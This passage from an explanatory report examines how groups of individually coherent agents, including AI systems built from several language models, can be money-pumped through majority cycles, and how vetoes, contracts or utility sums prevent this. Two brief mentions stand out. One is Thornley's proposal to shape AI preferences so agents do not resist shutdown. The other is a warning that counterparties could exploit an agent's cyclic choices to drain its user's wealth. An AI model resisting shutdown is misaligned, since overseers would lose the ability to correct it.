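He then turns to a couple who share their possessions and can each trade without asking the other. In this report's notation, suppose the wife has voter 3's ranking and the husband has voter 2's. The wife swaps A for C, the husband swaps C for B, and the wife swaps B for A⁻. Each swap is rational for the person who makes it, even if both know what is happening. Rabinowicz thinks it desirable for the couple to act as a unit, but he denies that rationality requires it of either spouse. He sees no essential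 difference between this case and one person's need to coordinate their decisions over time.

Gustafsson does see a difference, and explains it in reply to the philosopher Brian Hedden. Hedden compares a person at successive times to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both players prefer the outcome when both cooperate, A, to the outcome when both defect, A⁻. But each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players end up with A⁻. Gustafsson points out that the dilemma arises only because the players have different preferences. In a money pump, the person has the same preferences throughout and knows what they chose earlier, so they should be able to avoid the loss.

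This is a strong reply to Rabinowicz about one person, but it counts against extending the argument to groups, because the voters have different preferences, as the players do. The cases differ in that voters 1 and 3 accept A⁻ only because they predict that refusing would lead to B, whereas a player in the dilemma would defect whatever they predicted. But in both cases everyone chooses rationally, and everyone would prefer a result that they could have reached together.

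### The puzzle of the hats

A sure loss would be harder to excuse if the members of a group wanted the same thing, began with the same beliefs and trusted one another to reason well. Rabinowicz thought he had found such a case, but he and Luc Bovens later concluded that the example fails.

In *The Puzzle of the Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010) imagine three players who each put on a hat in the dark. Each hat is black or white, decided by a separate toss of a fair coin. The players care only about the group's total winnings, and any of them may bet on the group's behalf. Six of the eight possible combinations include both colours, so the chance of a mix is 3/4. A bookie sells the group a $3 ticket that pays $4 if the colours are mixed.

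The lights then go on, and each player sees the other two hats but not their own. The bookie offers $2 to buy back one such ticket. At least one player always sees two hats of the same colour. For that player, the chance of mixed colours is now 1/2, so $2 seems a fair price. If someone sells, the two $4 payouts cancel out and the group is certain to lose $1.

The mistake is to assume that this player will sell. Suppose Alice sees two white hats, and the plan is for anyone who sees a matching pair to offer to sell. If Alice's own hat is black, she is the only one who sees a matching pair, and by selling she costs the group $2. If her hat is white, Bob and Carol also see matching pairs, so one of them will make the sale and the group will gain $2 without her. By saying nothing, Alice prevents the possible loss without giving up the possible gain. This raises the group's expected gain on the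 second bet from $0 to $1.

Bob and Carol can reason in the same way, so the plan is not an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own). Nobody selling is an equilibrium. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) note in *Bets on Hats* that there is a second equilibrium, in which everyone offers to sell whatever they see, but it does not survive even a small chance that players make mistakes. The bookie therefore cannot count on finding a seller.

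Offering a better price doesn't let the bookie guarantee a loss for the group again. If he offers about $2.67, a certain sale would still cost the group 33 cents overall, but the players can avoid making a sale certain. If they cannot talk beforehand, each should offer to sell with a probability of about 29% when they see a matching pair. Judged before the lights go on, this earns the group an average of 14 cents on the second bet. Players who can talk beforehand do better by choosing one person to sell if that person sees a matching pair, which earns an average of 33 cents. If all three always offered to sell when they saw a matching pair, the group would lose an average of 33 cents.

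Bovens and Rabinowicz say that a sure loss would not have been very worrying if each player had been pursuing their own winnings, because the prisoner's dilemma has a similar structure. With a common goal, a sure loss would have meant a breakdown in group rationality. This suggests that the group pump is possible because the voters' goals conflict. Alice anticipates what the others will do and stays silent for everyone's benefit. Voters 1 and 3 also anticipate what will happen, but they use this to avoid voter 2's favorite option.

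However, the puzzle does not prove that a common goal always protects a group. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that a group can still be led into a sure loss when only one member could be willing to take the second bet, as with Christensen's couple, because that member has no reason to leave the bet to someone else.

A majority cycle can also arise among people who share a goal. Three doctors who all want to cure the same patient could rank treatments A, B and C as the three voters do, because each has seen different evidence. If they voted on one change of treatment at a time, someone who charged for each change could lead them around the cycle. The doctors might agree on a treatment if they shared their evidence, but sharing evidence would not settle a disagreement that came only from different tastes.

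## What does the pump imply for AI systems made of several agents?

Writers on AI risk often assume that a highly capable AI system will act as if it were maximising one utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. They usually support this with a coherence argument, reasoning that an agent that acts otherwise can be exploited or will waste resources, so developers, competitors or the agent itself will tend to remove the weakness. Thornley (2023) writes in *There are no coherence theorems* that the AI safety community had been discussing such arguments for about fifteen years.

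The three-voter example makes it harder to apply the argument to a composite agent, because each voter is coherent and the group is not. Many AI systems consist of several language models, and *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes majority voting as one of the most straightforward ways to combine their outputs. Pressure to avoid exploitation might make such a system coherent, but the system could also escape exploitation by changing how its members decide, and not every rule that stops the pump produces a single utility function.

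### Why a veto stops the pump

Under the unanimity rule, a change happens only if no member objects. Suppose the group holds A, and a setter can make any offers in any order, charging only for changes that pass. Voter 1 can keep the group at A by voting against every offer, so a foresighted voter 1 will not choose a strategy that leads to something they like less than A. A short-sighted voter 1 approves only changes that don't make them worse off, so they never like what the group holds less than what it held before. Either way, the group cannot end with A⁻.

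A single veto is enough to prevent a unanimous loss, because an outcome that is worse for everyone is worse for whoever holds the veto. This is why the theorem that an agenda setter can take everything through side payments covers only rules that give nobody a veto. A veto would also have protected the couple who bet on the weather, since each spouse would have rejected the other's bet.

A veto protects only against losses that its holder can recognise. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tested several rules for voting on changes to a shared model. Under unanimity, all three parties approved a change that affected cases one of them had not sampled, and the change broke as many inputs as it fixed. Unanimity also let a mistaken party block a correct fix.

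### The pizza committee

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth used vetoes to argue that a system can be unexploitable without having a utility function. His example is a committee whose members must all agree to any change in its pizza toppings. One member wants pepperoni, with or without mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms, with or without pepperoni. They will add either topping to a plain cheese pizza, and will add the second topping to a pizza that has only one, but they will never swap one topping for the other.

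No utility function over pizzas describes this behaviour. If pepperoni had higher utility, the committee would swap mushrooms for pepperoni. If the utilities were equal, it would swap mushrooms for pepperoni plus one cent. It refuses both trades because the mushroom lover would lose a topping. The committee's preferences are therefore incomplete, because it neither prefers one of these two options to the other nor is indifferent between them.

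Wentworth also argued the converse, that when there are finitely many options, any preferences without cycles match those of some committee of utility maximisers with vetoes, even if the preferences have gaps. He sees markets as an example. Traders accept deals that leave none of them worse off, so which deals go through depends on who holds the wealth. Two markets with the same prices can therefore respond differently to the same offer.

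This argument depends on each member having a veto. If no member's own ranking cycles, the group's unanimous preferences can't cycle either, but its majority preferences can. Wentworth's result therefore doesn't protect three voters who decide by majority. If each of them had a veto, they would keep whichever of A, B and C they started with, and the only change they would all accept is from A⁻ to A.

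### What vetoes cost

Vetoes can also block profitable trades. Suppose the pizza committee has mushrooms, and each member values their favourite topping at $10 and the other at nothing. An outsider offers each member $1 if the committee swaps mushrooms for pepperoni, and another $1 if it swaps back.

| What the committee has | Value to pepperoni lover | Value to mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | $0 | $10 |
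| Pepperoni and $1 each | $11 | $1 |
| Mushrooms and $2 each | $2 | $12 |

Both members would gain from the two swaps together, but the mushroom lover vetoes the first. This is a money pump in reverse, since the outsider would pay the committee to return to where it started. To collect the money, the members could sign a contract in which the mushroom lover gives up the veto on the first swap and the pepperoni lover gives it up on the second. The contract must be binding, because after the first swap the pepperoni lover would rather stop.

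A contract can help even when there is only one offer. Suppose a fair coin decides which topping the committee starts with, and the outsider then offers each member $1 to swap it for the other. If either member can veto the swap, each has an even chance of ending up with their favourite, and that chance is worth $5 on average. If they agree beforehand to accept the swap, each still has an even chance and also gets $1, for an average of $6. They must agree before the toss, because afterwards the member whose favourite came up will want to veto the swap.

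In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell used this kind of reasoning against Wentworth's earlier essay. They argued that members have an incentive to make such contracts, and that the contracts fill the gaps in the committee's preferences. A committee that always swaps toppings for $1 acts like a single agent that wants money and is indifferent between the toppings. On this view, avoiding waste, rather than avoiding exploitation, pushes a committee towards a single utility function.

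Wentworth and Lorell attached caveats about foresight and differing beliefs. Members who don't see the offers coming have no reason to sign a contract in time, and members who disagree about the future may want a contract whose terms depend on who turns out to be right. In 2017, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell showed that an efficient agreement between parties with differing beliefs gives more weight over time to the party whose predictions come true. A system built on that agreement would not maximise any fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

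Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote up a dialogue with Wentworth that distinguishes being impossible to pump from never passing up guaranteed gains. In one example, Alice and Bob are offered two trades. In the first, Alice would lose one pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. In the second, Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would lose two mushrooms. If each has a veto, Alice blocks the first trade and Bob blocks the second. If they accepted both, Alice would be two peppers ahead and could give one to Bob.

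Soares expected sufficiently capable agents to find such arrangements because they value the resources, although they would also need some shared idea of a fair split. Wentworth replied that many systems, from bacteria to financial markets, can't be pumped but still miss possible gains. Soares accepted this as a description of existing systems, but not as a forecast for very powerful AI.

Language models have missed gains of this sort in experiments. Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had three copies of a model represent three groups. One copy chose the final offer, and all three voted on it. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, and each game produced two final offers under each voting rule. With majority voting, 15 of the 24 offers passed, each leaving one group worse off. Every game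 included a plan that would have benefited all three groups, but when all three copies had to agree, only two of the 24 offers passed, both of them plans of this kind.

Fuad Ali then ran 60 games under unanimity with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The second group asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second group vetoed it, so the proposer's own group got 41 instead of the 51 it would have received under the requested plan. In all 60 games, the group at risk asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but such a plan passed in only 6. When the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, the figure rose to 31, about what choosing plans at random would achieve. These proposers were told that they needed all three votes, so the failures reflect poor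 planning as well as the harm done by vetoes. More capable models might miss fewer gains.

### Can an agent keep its gaps without waste?

Thornley argues that the theorems people cite in coherence arguments do not support those arguments. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness, but not that an agent which violates an axiom will be exploited. Thornley therefore treats it as an open question whether advanced AI agents will satisfy the axioms. He also has a practical interest in incomplete preferences, because he has proposed giving them to AI agents so that the agents don't resist being shut down.

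According to Thornley, an agent with gaps can avoid losses if it never chooses an option that it likes less than one it turned down earlier. A single agent with the pizza committee's gaps that followed this policy might swap mushrooms for pepperoni, but it would then refuse to swap pepperoni for mushrooms minus $1, because it could have kept the mushrooms for free. Gustafsson objects to such policies. By the time of the second offer, the free mushrooms are gone, and nothing still available is better than mushrooms minus $1, so the agent has no reason to rule that option out. But his objection is about what rationality requires. Even if he is right, a system that developers trained to follow the policy would avoid the loss.

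Sami Petersen replied to Wentworth and Lorell in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under Petersen's rule, an agent compares whole plans and never follows one that is worse than another it could have chosen. He proves that such an agent avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains without completing its preferences. None of the gaps in its preferences close over time unless new options appear, and even then there is a limit on how many can close.

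Petersen thinks the disagreement comes from the decision rule. In his view, Wentworth and Lorell assume an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps the default unless it prefers something else. Wentworth expected the counterexamples to matter less in a larger world with more opportunities to trade, but Petersen replied that his proofs hold for any number of choices.

The proofs are about a single agent, and a committee has a further problem. In the pizza example, Petersen's rule excludes refusing both offers and keeping the mushrooms, because mushrooms and $2 each is better for both members. But it permits stopping at pepperoni and $1 each, because neither of the last two rows in the table is better than the other for both members. A single agent with gaps in its preferences could accept either result. A mushroom lover with a veto would not risk ending up with pepperoni, so the committee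 still needs a contract.

### Adding up utilities or ranks

Instead of using vetoes, a group could choose whichever option has the highest weighted sum of its members' utilities. If member i gives option x a utility of uᵢ(x) and has weight wᵢ, the group maximises:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + w₃u₃(x)

A weighted sum of the members' values gives each option a single number, so the group's preferences cannot cycle. With equal weights and the dollar values from the three-voter example, A, B and C each total $30 and A⁻ totals $27, so the group would never swap any of the three for A⁻. A composite agent that follows this rule behaves like a single coherent agent.

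The members still have to agree on the weights, and the weights decide the result. If voter 1 counts double, the totals for A, B and C become $50, $40 and $30, so A wins. We can't tell from the voters' rankings whether voter 1 cares twice as much. We couldn't tell from their choices between gambles either, because those choices don't fix the unit of each person's utility. Voter 1 also has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares. A developer who builds all the members of an AI system can set the weights, but agents that work for different owners would have to negotiate them.

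The Borda count avoids comparing how much members care, but its ranking can change with the list of options, as when adding A⁻ broke the three-way tie. If a setter shows the group only two options at a time, the Borda count gives the same result as majority voting, and the pump works as before. To protect itself, the group would need to rank every option it might be offered, and do so before the first trade.

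### Cycles in training data

Developers face a similar problem when they train language models on human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developers use these comparisons to build a reward model, which scores each response. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences don't cycle.

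Suppose three annotators rank responses A, B and C as the three voters do. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar example to show that the standard method of scoring responses can give different rankings depending on which pairs the annotators compare. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the method puts A first. If they compare only B with C and C with A, it puts B first. The scores never form a cycle that could be exploited, but whoever selects the pairs can influence which response comes first, much as an agenda setter can influence a vote.

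*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that training should preserve such disagreement by letting the model choose among responses at random. Liu and colleagues find that one existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, would in theory do this whenever no response beats all the others.

It is less clear how often annotators' majorities cycle. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings of three responses produced a cycle. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Their proof assumes that annotators draw their rankings independently from the same random process, which may favour some responses. If it does, majorities in a large enough group of annotators will usually prefer the more popular responses, so cycles among a handful of responses will be rare.

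These results come from theory and simulation. Some studies use real training data, but they create or remove cycles instead of counting them, so they don't show how common cycles are either. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) created cycles for its experiments by comparing each pair of responses on a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that corrects comparisons, or gives them less weight, when they create cycles that contradict a reward model aligned with human judgements.

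### Cycles and losses among AI models

Individual models often give cyclic answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models as judges of long answers and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks, using different wordings and both orders of each pair. It found cycles that no single ranking with random noise could explain.

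A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the answers better than a single ranking did. For GPT-OSS 20B's choices in moral dilemmas, the mixture was equivalent to almost four equally weighted rankings, while one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B. Chawla and colleagues compare a model to a parliament, but do not claim that it contains separate agents. Still, a model that behaved like a mixture of rankings might be exploitable. If it picked one of the three voters' rankings at random for each decision, it would accept each trade in the pump with a probability of two-thirds. An exploiter who repeated refused offers would eventually lead it round the cycle.

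Cycles can also appear when the "voters" are performance measures. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) had measures such as accuracy and running time vote on which AI models were better, and found a majority cycle in 51 of 57 test subjects. It counted a subject if any three of the six measures produced a cycle, so the figure shows how easy it is to find a cycle by looking for one. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, majority voting passed opposite corrections from two parties in turn, so the shared model switched back and forth.

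None of these studies tested whether an exploiter could pump a committee of AI models. Cyclic majority preferences alone do not show that a committee can be pumped, because the models might foresee the loss or refuse to pay. Fuad Ali's committees voted on real proposals, but each game ended after one final offer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) warns that a counterparty could use an AI agent's cyclic choices to extract wealth from the person it acts for, but this warning concerns a single model.

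The closest evidence of actual losses concerns beliefs. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies systems in which several models each estimate part of a larger question. In one case, four models each gave the probability that the largest US AI startup to go public in 2026 would come from a particular sector. The sectors covered every possibility, but the probabilities added up to 2.5 instead of 1. Kotawala found inconsistent probabilities in 33% to 94% of the 1,876 groups of related questions, depending on how the questions were related.

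On 1,770 bets with known results, relying on the inconsistent probabilities led to a loss of 0.115 nats per bet, or roughly 11% if read in terms of wealth. The loss almost disappeared when bettors made the probabilities consistent before betting. A mathematical correction that moved the estimates to the nearest consistent set solved the problem, but asking another model to combine them did not.
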